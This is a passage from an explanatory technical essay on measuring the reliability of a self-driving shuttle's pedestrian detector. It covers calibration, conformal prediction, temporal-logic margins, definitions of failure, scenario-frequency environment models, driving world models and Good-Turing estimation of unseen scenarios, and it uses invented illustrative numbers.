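An expected value is easier to calculate than a whole distribution, but Meyer's *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability* (1981) treats it as only partial information about performance. Under the first rewards, for example, the shuttle's two scores differ by 0.004, which does not show that one version touches ten times as many people as the other. Meyer also warns that a few coarse levels are suitable for checking a finished design but may not reveal how to improve a poor one. The town's engineers would probably also want a continuous variable, such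 as the smallest distance between the shuttle and a pedestrian on each trip.

### Uncertainty and calibration

Meyer's other candidate was uncertainty. The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and engineers can train five detectors from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Neither number requires a label, but neither is necessarily reliable. If all five detectors were trained on the same images without umbrellas, they may all indicate with equal confidence that a street is empty when the umbrella woman is in it.

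Confidence scores become more useful if they are *calibrated*, which means that about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 really contain a pedestrian. To check this, engineers sort the boxes into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over the bins m

Here n is the number of boxes, n_m is the number in bin m, conf_m is their average score, and acc_m is the fraction that contain a pedestrian. Suppose the detector outputs 1,000 boxes, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 800 boxes with an average score of 0.95, and 90% of them contain a pedestrian. The second has 200 boxes with an average score of 0.60, and 50% of them contain a pedestrian. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

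Calibration error depends on the same disputed labels as a miss rate, because someone has to label the boxes to find out which ones are right. It also leaves out misses, since a woman for whom the detector outputs no box has no score to include in the sum. A detector can be perfectly calibrated even if it gives every box the same score, equal to the overall fraction of boxes that are right. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore ask for discrimination as well, meaning that the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

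Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared simple corrections, which engineers fit to the scores after training, with methods that change the training itself. The simple corrections produced lower calibration error, in one comparison by more than seven percentage points. But engineers fit these corrections using particular labelled images, so they may not suit the shuttle on a wet November evening.

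When a component outputs a number, engineers can estimate the whole distribution of its errors. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) do this in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* for a drone that taxis itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate from camera images how far its nose wheel is from the centreline. They model the uncertainty in the network's errors with a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution over functions, and relate it to the probability that the aircraft stays within a permitted distance of the line.

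This assurance measure still depends on a notion of correctness to define both errors and failures. An error is the difference between the network's output and the required output, and Asaadi and colleagues say that it may become a failure when it exceeds a specified bound. They have an advantage over the shuttle's engineers because they can measure the true distance to a painted line with a tape measure.

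### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* adds a safety margin to a model's outputs, with a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. Suppose the shuttle's engineers collect 999 labelled scenes that each contain a pedestrian. In each scene, they record how much the detector overestimated the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The 990th smallest of these errors is 1.2 metres. From then on, the shuttle subtracts 1.2 metres from every distance it estimates.

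For a new scene of the same kind, the true distance will be at least as large as the corrected estimate with a probability of at least 99%. In general, engineers choose an acceptable error rate α, calculate an error score for each of n labelled examples, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. The set C(X) of all answers whose score doesn't exceed the threshold then satisfies:

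P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the true answer for a new input X. The proof needs no assumption about the neural network. It needs only that the new example and the labelled ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

The method also accounts for missed people. If the detector finds nobody in a scene that contains someone, the overestimate is infinite. If that happens in ten or more of the 999 scenes, the 990th smallest error is infinite, and no finite margin provides the 99% guarantee.

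The guarantee no longer holds if the scenes the detector meets in service aren't exchangeable with those the engineers collected. If they collected their scenes in summer, it may not hold in winter. If they retrain the detector, they must measure the errors again. Successive frames of one video aren't exchangeable with scenes from a hundred different days, so the 1% of errors may come in long runs. These are especially dangerous for a shuttle that can tolerate one missed frame but not twelve in a row.

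Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over scenes. If umbrellas appear in 1% of scenes, the margin could be too small in every one of those scenes and the 99% guarantee would still hold. Engineers can make a separate guarantee for umbrella scenes by collecting enough of them, but only if they have already identified umbrellas as a case to check.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how far the probability that a prediction set contains the true label can fall below 1 − α. The limit depends on how far the data depart from exchangeability, and engineers can reduce the loss by giving more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble current conditions. This is reassuring when conditions change gradually, as when days get shorter. But engineers would normally have to assume the size of the departure, because they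 can't measure it directly.

### The margin by which a rule holds

A rule about behaviour normally yields yes or no. *Signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, also yields a signed number, which its users call robustness. The number is positive if the behaviour satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. For a quantity x, a limit c, and rules φ and ψ, the main definitions are:

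- ρ(x > c) = x − c
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(always φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) over the period
- ρ(eventually φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) over the period

One rule is that the moving shuttle must always stay more than 1 metre from any person. In the earlier crossing example, the shuttle stopped 1.5 metres short of the woman, so its margin was +0.5 metres. It travels 25 centimetres per frame, so two more missed frames would have used up that margin. Recording only a pass would have left out how close the result was.

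The shuttle stopped half a metre past the stop line, so its margin was −0.5 metres under the rule that it must always stay behind the line. If the town requires the shuttle to follow both rules, the combined margin is the smaller of the two, −0.5. The method makes the conflict between the rules precise but doesn't determine which rule the town should have written. Driving rules of the kind already described can also be put in this form, but their limits would still be disputed.

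Margins in different units are also hard to compare. If one rule's margin is 0.5 metres and another's is 0.8 seconds, the distance is the smaller number. But if engineers measure the distance in feet, it is about 1.6, and the time is then the smaller number. They have to decide how many metres count as much as a second, and the same problem arises with rewards.

This measure needs a rule but no labelled images. Like the RSS formula, it also needs the true positions of the people in the street rather than the detector's estimates.

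*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) combines two of these measures to handle uncertainty about the future. Its monitor predicts how a system will move, calculates the margin for the predicted motion and subtracts an allowance for prediction error, which comes from conformal prediction. If the result is still positive, the system will satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability. The paper tests the method in simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. The guarantee requires the test runs to be exchangeable with those used to set the allowance, so it fails under the conditions already described.

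### Consistency

Engineers can also ask whether the detector gives the same answer when nothing important has changed. They take N images x_i, make a small change t to each, and count how often the outputs agree once they have allowed for the change:

K = (1/N) · (number of images for which C(x_i) matches C(t(x_i)))

K is the rate at which the metamorphic relations of the previous section hold. The shuttle's camera already supplies the small changes in input, because two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same street. Suppose a pedestrian's box disappears or reappears between frames in 40 of 1,000 pairs. K is then 0.96, and the engineers have 40 pairs to inspect without having labelled any data.

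K needs no labels, although somebody must decide which changes are small and what counts as a match. It comes closest to what Meyer asked for, but such a measure can miss an error that the detector repeats. If the detector overlooks the woman with the umbrella in twelve frames in a row, its output for her is perfectly consistent even though it is wrong each time.

Pan and colleagues distinguish whether a system does the same thing in every repeated trial from whether it succeeds in every trial. An engineer can check the first by comparing outputs, but the second requires a definition of success. Succeeding every time is also a demanding standard. If a shuttle handles each crossing properly with a probability of 0.99 and the crossings are independent, it handles twenty in a row with a probability of only 0.82. The crossings may well not be independent, because a detector that has trouble with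 rain has trouble at every crossing on a rainy day.

The time until the first inconsistency can also be informative. Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Li, Krishnan and Padman of how long language models remain consistent when someone in the conversation is trying to mislead them. An abrupt change of meaning sharply raised the risk of an inconsistent answer, and the study's statistical models could give a warning beforehand. For the shuttle, engineers could similarly measure how long the detector keeps detecting a pedestrian and whether its scores drop shortly before it stops.

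### Whether reliability needs a definition of failure

Raw uncertainty and agreement between outputs are therefore the only measures here that need neither labels nor a rule about good behaviour. Meyer would presumably have seen this as a reason to look for more such measures. Pan and colleagues take the opposite view, that a claim about reliability is valid only if it has a definition of failure, an operational envelope (much the same as an operational design domain) and documented evidence. They describe these three requirements as a "reliability triangle".

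*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) had already named failure, time and environment as the key elements of any definition of reliability. The argument is that a failure rate is a count of events divided by exposure, such as trips or miles, and nobody can count the events without first defining them.

The two versions of the shuttle strongly support this argument. In the table below, the four probabilities stay the same and only what counts as a failure changes.

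| Definition of failure | Version A | Version B | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything short of a smooth trip | 3% of trips | 5% of trips | A |
| A call for remote help, or worse | 0.5% of trips | 0.5% of trips | Neither |
| Contact with a person | 0.01% of trips | 0.001% of trips | B |

If the manufacturer says only that version A is "more reliable", the town learns nothing. It might even be misled, because a passenger is likely to take the phrase to mean smoother trips, and a pedestrian to take it to mean less risk of being hit.

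The town can learn a good deal from the four probabilities without deciding which outcomes count as failure. The claim "95% of trips are smooth, and one in 100,000 involves contact" is meaningful and can be checked, but it requires definitions of the levels, a stated environment and evidence. So the corner of the triangle that Pan and colleagues reserve for failure could hold any clear set of outcomes. Success and failure are the simplest such set. The town needs to decide what counts as failure only when it has to act, for example by refusing to run a shuttle that touches someone more than once in 50,000 trips.

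The risk measure that Pan and colleagues propose comes quite close to Meyer's position:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Somebody has to define a violation, but its severity is graded, like a reward. They add that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, which makes the average a poor summary. If 99 contacts in 100 brush a sleeve, with a severity of 1, and the other kills someone, with a severity of 10,000, the average severity is about 101, which is far from both values.

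A clear definition of failure can also be the wrong one. In one example, Pan and colleagues analyse 479 "disengagements", in which cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. They acknowledge that this easily counted measure misses dangerous behaviour when no one takes over. The driverless shuttle has nobody on board to take over, so the definition would have to change before anyone could apply it there.

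Pan and colleagues disagree with Meyer less than it first appears, because the two sides are mostly discussing different things. Pan and colleagues are concerned with whole systems in use. Meyer asked for measures that do not depend on a definition of failure, but only for AI systems in isolation.

For the detector in isolation, measures that do not depend on a definition of failure are useful for finding problems. Engineers can use the 40 flickering boxes, or the scenes on which five detectors disagree, to decide which images to label next. Pan and colleagues seem to be right that these measures can't justify trust in the detector, since it may be consistently and confidently wrong.

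Their own demand is hard to meet for the detector, however, because nobody can write down its correct output for every image. The engineers could instead define a detector failure by its effect on the shuttle as a whole. They know that twelve missed frames in a row use up the whole margin when someone steps out 8 metres ahead, so they could count such a run as a failure in that situation. This definition would be based on the harm the detector could cause rather than on the labels, but it would cover only a situation they had already described.

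## Building a model of the operating environment

Missing twelve frames in a row is dangerous when someone steps out 8 metres ahead of the shuttle, but the engineers also need to know what other situations the shuttle will meet and how often. An *environment model* represents those situations and their frequencies.

Suppose the shuttle touches one in every hundred people who step out close in front of it. (All the shuttle's numbers are still invented.) In a town where 400 people do this each year, it causes four contacts a year. In a town that bans kerbside parking, where only ten people do it, the same software causes one contact in ten years. A claim about the shuttle's safety is therefore a claim about the shuttle in a particular town:

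failure rate = Σ f(s) · P(failure | s), summed over all scenarios s

Here f(s) is how often scenario s occurs, and P(failure | s) is the probability that the shuttle fails in it. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises discussions among experts who took a similar view. They treated safety as a property of the whole system, and the operating environment as the primary source of uncertainty.

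With conventional software, engineers can sometimes leave f(s) out. For example, a proof that a sorting routine meets its specification holds for any list people sort. But engineers can assess the detector only by running it on images and counting its misses, and the count depends on which images they choose. If umbrellas appear in 1% of the test images but 5% of the images in service, misses caused by umbrellas will be about five times as common in service as in the test.

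An environment model can also supply the true positions needed to apply the RSS formula and to calculate the margin by which a rule holds, because engineers place the people in a simulated street themselves.

*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) models an environment as a state machine with two kinds of action. The agent triggers controllable actions, while uncontrollable actions are changes that happen in the environment without the agent. For example, a self-driving shuttle can brake, but it can't decide when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A thermostat's environment is only a room and a heater, whereas a self-driving car's contains people and objects whose number changes unpredictably. The state machine shows what can happen, but to support an assurance claim, engineers also have to estimate how likely each uncontrollable action is.

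### Writing down the operating conditions

Before listing conditions, the engineers have to decide where the system ends. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that system failures often result from drawing this boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate surroundings. Whether the person who answers the shuttle's calls for help is part of the system or its environment, someone has to model how long she takes to answer.

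The shuttle's ODD so far is too loose to build from. "Daylight" could end at sunset or half an hour later, and "without snow" could refer to snow in the air or on the ground. ISO 34503, an international standard, provides a taxonomy and a format for such definitions, which group the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. In that form, the shuttle's ODD might read:

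- Scenery: two-lane town streets, asphalt with one stretch of cobbles, marked crossings, parking along one kerb.
- Environmental conditions: sun above the horizon, rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, no snow falling or lying.
- Dynamic elements: pedestrians, cyclists, cars and vans, with the shuttle itself at no more than 18 km/h.

Engineers can also write the entries in a form that software can process. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) does this with a language for configuration files. How much detail to include depends on the purpose. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) treats the standard's detail as a drawback for comparing vehicles and proposes a simpler scheme, which assumes that a vehicle that can drive on a type of road can handle the markings, signs and surfaces that usually occur there. That may be reasonable for comparing products,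 but it would leave out the cobbles on the shuttle's route.

The conditions in an ODD may differ from those the vehicle will meet. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that ISO 34503 uses a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that isn't designed for snow but will be used in London, where it occasionally snows. The framework, which the university developed with the driving-software company Wayve, checks whether the training and test data include snow anyway.

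The shuttle's environment model therefore has to extend beyond its ODD. If snow starts halfway round the loop, the shuttle still has to get its passengers somewhere safe. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the industry has no common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its ODD, and that ODDs are poorly specified and inconsistent. Engineers can also define much smaller "micro-ODDs", which Bloomfield and Rushby consider as a way to limit a guard's reliance on AI.

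### Six layers of a street

The shuttle's ODD doesn't mention umbrellas, because an ODD sets limits without listing everything within them. To list what lies within them, engineers need a more systematic description of the street. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended a scheme that the German research project PEGASUS had used for motorways to cover towns.

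| Layer | Typical contents | On the shuttle's loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Roads, markings, signs, traffic lights | The lane, the crossing and its stop line |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | A hedge beside the crossing |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings | A stop line hidden by leaves |
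| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians and animals, moving or still | A parked van, the woman and her umbrella |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | Rain and low sun |
| 6. Digital information | States of traffic lights, radio messages, network coverage | The connection to the remote helper |

Layers 1 to 3 stay fixed throughout a scenario, while the upper layers can change. A parked van belongs to layer 4 because it could drive off. Some objects are split between layers, such as a traffic light, which belongs to layer 1 while its changing colour belongs to layer 6. The shuttle's engineers can describe the road and buildings once and reuse that description for every scenario on the loop.

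The layers also work as a checklist. An engineer listing what could hide a pedestrian might think only of parked vans, but going through the layers would also suggest the hedge, a roadworks fence and fog. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds the layers into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things, properties and relations that a computer can process.

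Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what is physically observable. They exclude goals, norms and expected behaviour, so engineers can describe the street without agreeing on what counts as a failure. They also exclude whatever depends on one actor's viewpoint. The description includes the positions of the van, the woman and the shuttle, but not that the van hides her from the shuttle. Engineers have to work that out from the positions.

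### From a street to a scenario

A *functional scenario* describes a course of events in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A *logical scenario* adds parameters and their ranges. These might be how far ahead of the shuttle the pedestrian steps out (0 to 20 metres), how fast she walks (0.5 to 3 metres per second), whether it is raining and whether she has an open umbrella. A *concrete scenario* gives every parameter a single value, for example 7 metres, 1.5 metres per second, rain and an open umbrella.

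Choosing the parameters means deciding what to ignore. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes a car cutting into the lane with two numbers, its distance from the automated vehicle and the rate at which that distance changes. These are enough to calculate whether the vehicles collide if the automated vehicle has the other car's position. Testing a camera would also require parameters for the car's colour, the light and the rain.

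Engineers also need to know how likely each value in the model is. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that only 9 of 45 studies in one group used realistic distributions. The others assumed that every value in a range was equally likely. Under that assumption, 40% of the people who step out in front of the shuttle do so within 8 metres of it. If the true figure on the loop is 10%, the model contains four times as many close encounters as it should.

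Treating parameters as independent can cause a larger error. Suppose 10% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happen in rain and 5% involve an open umbrella. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.5% of encounters. But people open umbrellas mostly when it rains, so the true figure is close to 5%, about ten times as high. The detector may cope with a wet lens or an umbrella alone but fail when both occur together, and a model that assumes independence would greatly underestimate how often they do.

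### Counting how often each scenario occurs

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines the exposure to a category of scenarios C as the expected number of encounters in an hour of driving:

E[n_C] = Σ n · P(n_C = n), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

To estimate how often a scenario occurs, engineers tag activities such as braking or changing lanes in recorded drives, then search for the combination of tags that describes the scenario and count the matches. The recordings need to come from the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD).

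*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) separates the exposure e of a functional scenario from p(x), the probability of particular parameter values x once that scenario occurs. The frequency of a concrete scenario is then e · p(x). Suppose the shuttle's engineers record 500 hours on the loop with a human driver and find 50 people stepping out from behind parked vehicles, an exposure of 0.1 per hour. Five of the 50 stepped out less than 8 metres ahead, a probability of 0.1, so these close cases occur 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times per hour.

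The last column of the table applies the rates to the town's ten shuttles, which run for 40,000 hours a year between them.

| Scenario | Count in 500 hours | Rate per hour | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses the crossing, no open umbrella | 6,000 | 12 | 480,000 |
| Person uses the crossing under an open umbrella | 300 | 0.6 | 24,000 |
| Person steps out from behind a vehicle, at least 8 metres ahead | 45 | 0.09 | 3,600 |
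| Person steps out less than 8 metres ahead, no open umbrella | 5 | 0.01 | 400 |
| Person steps out less than 8 metres ahead under an open umbrella | 0 | Below 0.006 | Below 240 |

The lower rows matter most for safety and have the least data. With only five events, a 95% confidence interval for the yearly figure of 400 runs from about 130 to 930. An event with a count of zero could still occur at a rate of up to about 3 divided by the hours observed, at 95% confidence, which is 0.006 per hour or 240 a year.

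The engineers could instead assume that one person under an umbrella steps out for every twenty others, the same ratio as among people who use the crossing. That would mean 20 people under umbrellas step out each year, a twelfth of the upper limit. The assumption may well be wrong, though, because people hurry in the rain and umbrellas block their view.

The tags can also be wrong. If the engineers use the shuttle's own detector to find pedestrians in the recordings, it will miss many of the people under umbrellas, and the model will make the detector's worst case look very rare. The engineers need human annotators, or at least a sensor that doesn't make the same mistakes.

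Crash records contain more dangerous events than recordings of everyday driving, but rates from the two sources may not be comparable. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), which uses both, calculates rates from the recordings by counting crashes and rates from crash records by counting vehicles in crashes, so a crash between two of the selected vehicles counts twice in the crash-record rates. Rates for a given scenario can also differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between fatal and non-fatal crashes. An engineer who fills the gaps in the shuttle's table from crash records could easily put incompatible numbers in the same column.

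### Equations, simulations and learned models

The table shows how often people step out, but not how they move or what the camera captures. Engineers can represent the movement and the camera images with equations, a hand-built simulation, or a model trained on recordings.

An *analytical model* consists of equations. Some are physical, like the formula for stopping distance, and others describe chance. In a Markov model, for example, the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. Suppose the shuttle's crossing is empty for 50 seconds on average, then someone waits for 5 seconds and crosses for 10. The crossing is then occupied for 10/65 of the time, or about 15%. Anyone can check this calculation and see its assumptions. It assumes that a person who has waited for a minute is no more likely to step out in the next second than someone who has just arrived, which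 is false of impatient people.

*MTBF Model for AVs* applies equations of this kind to motorways. For each range of speeds, it combines the probability of driving in that range, the rate of perception misses and the probability of being in a potentially dangerous situation. The traffic figures come from recordings. In one speed range, which accounted for 64.0% of driving time, vehicles spent 2.1% of that time behind a decelerating vehicle, 0.3% behind a slower but accelerating one, and 15.2% behind a slower one at constant speed. But the equations have to take the miss rate as an input because they contain no images to run a detector on.

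A *hand-built simulation* can contain images. Engineers construct the street in three dimensions, write rules for how people and vehicles move, and calculate what the camera would see. They know every position exactly and can rerun a scenario with one thing changed. But the simulation includes only what someone thought to build, so if nobody modelled umbrellas, the shuttle will never encounter one, however long it drives in simulation. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) describes building each conventional environment as slow, specialist work.

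A *world model* learns from recordings how an environment looks and how it changes in response to actions, so engineers don't have to build each object. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents Wayve's world model, which generates video from several cameras at once for streets in Britain, the United States and Germany. Waymo (2026) announced a world model in February that also generates the output of lidar, the laser scanner on its cars. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Engineers can control how the simulated car drives, the layout of the scene, the weather and the time of day.

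Such a model could put thousands of different umbrellas in front of the shuttle's detector. It could also generate an elephant, but engineers couldn't learn from that how often the shuttle will meet one. The videos used to train a general model are a poor guide to frequency because people tend to film unusual things. And when an engineer asks for a rare event, the output no longer reflects how common that event is. Engineers still have to get the frequencies from something like the shuttle's table.

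Driving logs have the opposite bias, because nearly all the driving in them ends safely. According to *ReSim* (2025), models that learn only from expert driving produce "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations". In an example from *StressDream* (2026), a world model that had not been trained on crashes made the other vehicle disappear just before a collision. After further training on collision data, the model generated the collision. In the shuttle's case, a model with the same error might remove the woman from the road just as the shuttle reached her, and the engineers would record a smooth trip.

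These errors are hard to notice because the pictures look right. Zhang and colleagues warn against confusing visual realism with reliability. They also see a danger in using the same world model to train and test a vehicle. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, the vehicle may learn to drive too fast and still score well. Wayve is nevertheless starting to use its models for evaluation. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported the company's claim that test results in its newer GAIA-3 model closely match those from real driving.

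### Joining the models

In a combined model of the kind Meyer proposed, a run for the shuttle might start with a scenario from the frequency table, such as a woman with an umbrella who steps out 7 metres ahead in the rain. A hand-built simulation places the van and moves the woman, and a world model turns this layout into twenty camera images a second. The real detector, tracker and planner process the images and send a braking command back to the simulation, which uses equations to calculate where the shuttle stops. The engineers can repeat this many times, running rare cases more often than they occur in reality and then correcting the results for the difference.

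Even if each part is sound, the combination can be wrong. The world model might draw a folded umbrella, or put the woman half a metre from her position in the simulation. The engineers would then judge the detector against a position that doesn't match the image.

One model can also omit a condition that another includes. Suppose the world model includes wet leaves on the road but the equations still assume dry asphalt. On the leaves, the shuttle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, so it needs about 6.7 metres to stop rather than its usual 5 metres. If a woman steps out 6 metres ahead, the shuttle stops a metre short of her in the combined model, but on the real street it would hit her.

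The same event can also be counted twice. The table already determines how often people step out, so if the simulated pedestrians also follow a rule that makes them do so at random, the combined model contains too many close encounters.

*ReSim* combines two kinds of model at an earlier stage. It adds dangerous driving from a hand-built simulator to the world model's training data to correct the bias towards safe driving. Nobody could safely collect these examples on a road, but using them makes the model's representation of dangerous driving depend partly on how well the simulator's developers understood such driving.

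### What makes a model conservative

Meyer also wanted environment models to represent reality conservatively. A natural definition is that a model is conservative for a claim if it predicts a failure rate at least as high as the true one. Errors in such a model may lead engineers to reject a safe shuttle, but they won't make a dangerous one look acceptable.

This definition refers to a failure rate, so nobody can apply it without a failure criterion. Suppose the model assumes that everyone standing at the kerb walks into the road. This assumption is pessimistic if the town is concerned about contact with a person, but extremely optimistic if the town is concerned about needless hard braking, because every hard stop in the model now has a good reason. Version B of the shuttle's software brakes needlessly on 4.5% of real trips but would never do so in simulation.

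Even with a criterion, engineers have to know which conditions make failure more likely. For brakes, they know from physics that a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance. They have no comparable theory for predicting whether rain or low sun is harder for the detector. If the model describes the weather as shares of operating time, increasing the share of rain reduces the share of other conditions. An engineer who doubles the share of rain to be cautious may therefore reduce the share of low sun, which may be where the detector does worst.

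An assumption can also be pessimistic for one manoeuvre and optimistic for another, even when the physics is clear. Suppose wet leaves limit both the shuttle and a moving van ahead of it to braking at 3 metres per second squared. The safe gap that RSS requires to a stationary object grows from 5.65 to about 7.7 metres, but the required gap to the van shrinks from about 4.1 to 3.5 metres because the van can't brake hard either. A model that assumes wet leaves around the whole loop is therefore pessimistic for stopping at the crossing and optimistic for following the van.

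The engineers could assume that the leaves are under the shuttle and the road is dry under the van, which raises the safe gap to about 6.1 metres. These conditions are conservative for both manoeuvres and can occur on a real street. But if the engineers choose the worst value for every parameter separately, they will eventually describe a street that can't exist, and no shuttle will pass.

Too much pessimism can also hide real differences between designs. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that missing a collision excuses dangerous driving, while inventing one penalises safe driving. The paper tests for invented collisions by running world models on clips of ordinary driving. On nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, no model generated a collision in more than 1% of cases. That rate is low for a video generator but could be far too high for the shuttle.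 If the world model added a false contact to 1% of trips, version A's contact rate would rise from 0.01% to about 1.01%, and version B's from 0.001% to about 1.001%. Both estimates would be conservative, but the tenfold difference between the versions would almost disappear.

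## Testing the environment model against the real world

Engineers can call a model conservative only if they know how far it departs from the street, and in which direction. Meyer listed this as a challenge of its own. The shuttle's model can be wrong about the town in three ways. It may lack a scenario altogether, such as a person crossing on stilts. It may include the scenario but make it too rare or too common. Or it may get the movements or the camera images within a scenario wrong, so that the simulated shuttle stops where the real one wouldn't. Perfect images don't correct a wrong frequency, so each error needs its own test. (The shuttle's numbers are still invented.)

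### Scenarios missing from the model

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The scenario of the woman with the umbrella was an unknown hazardous one, and became a known hazardous one when somebody thought of umbrellas.

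According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires engineers to evaluate the risk of scenarios in the known area explicitly, and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from those in the unknown area is low enough. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a manufacturer that doubles its catalogue from 500 scenarios to 1,000 has not shown that it has halved the remaining risk.

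Engineers can estimate how often unknown scenarios occur from the ones they have seen only once. The method dates back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Suppose the town's ten shuttles record 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, which takes about ten weeks. The engineers sort them into types and find that 40 types occur exactly once. With N₁ for the number of such types and n for the number of encounters, the Good-Turing estimate is:

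P(next encounter is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ / n = 40 / 100,000 = 0.0004

To see why, we can treat a randomly chosen one of the 100,000 encounters as if it had come last. Its type would have been new at that point only if it occurs nowhere else in the recordings, which is true of 40 of the 100,000. The next real encounter has almost the same chance of being a new type. At about 508,000 encounters a year, the fleet would meet types missing from the recordings about 200 times a year.

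The estimate doesn't show how long it would take to find the missing types. One town might have 110 unusual types that each turn up once in 100,000 encounters, and another might have 4,000 that each turn up once in ten million. In both towns, the recordings would contain about 40 types exactly once, and the unseen types would have a total probability of about 0.0004. To halve that probability, the fleet would need about seven more weeks of recording in the first town and nearly 14 more years in the second.

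*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may be too expensive in the second kind of town. Engineers can get some idea of which town they are in by counting the types that occur exactly twice. There would be about 20 in the first town and almost none in the second.

The estimate is fairly accurate in both towns, with a typical error of less than 0.0001, but the error can be much larger elsewhere. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error at about 0.61/n. For 100,000 encounters, that means a typical error of about 0.0025, or six times the estimate.

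A bigger problem is that the estimate of 4 in 10,000 depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into types. If the only types are "uses the crossing" and "steps out", both occur hundreds of times and the estimate is zero. If a type includes the pedestrian's exact clothes and walking speed, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 1. Ideally, a type would group encounters that the shuttle handles equally well, but engineers who don't yet know that umbrellas matter have no reason to make encounters with umbrellas a separate type.

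Regulators also have trouble deciding what belongs on the same list. A list without animals would have had no type for KitKat. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, when experts working on the UN rules reviewed a proposal in May 2026 to count animals as road users, some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects.

One example of a type is also too few to learn how the shuttle copes with it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good-Turing method from types with no examples to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. The five examples of people stepping out less than 8 metres ahead of the shuttle are probably fewer than any sensible minimum.

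Finally, the method assumes that encounters are independent. If twelve stilt-walkers cross during one carnival, their type occurs twelve times and doesn't count towards N₁, although the engineers saw stilts on only one day of the year. Counting the days on which each type occurs, instead of the encounters, reduces this error.

### Wrong frequencies

Engineers can test the model directly by comparing it with recordings that nobody used to build it. The shuttle's model predicts 60 people crossing under umbrellas in 100 hours. If the engineers record 100 new hours and find 95, chance probably doesn't explain the difference, unless those hours all fell in one wet week. To rule that out, they need recordings from many separate days.

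They also need to know how much a discrepancy matters. Let w(s) and m(s) be the shares of encounters that belong to scenario s in the real world and in the model, and write q(s) for P(failure | s). The earlier sum over scenarios then gives the true and computed risks per encounter:

R_w = Σ w(s) · q(s) and R_m = Σ m(s) · q(s)

The *total variation distance* between the world and the model is half the sum of the differences in share:

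D = ½ Σ |w(s) − m(s)|

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so D is also the total excess over the scenarios that are more common in the world than in the model. The difference in risk is Σ (w(s) − m(s)) · q(s). Scenarios that are rarer in the world can only lower this sum. The others add at most their excess, because q(s) can't be more than 1. So R_w − R_m is at most D, and the same argument with the world and the model exchanged gives:

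|R_w − R_m| ≤ D

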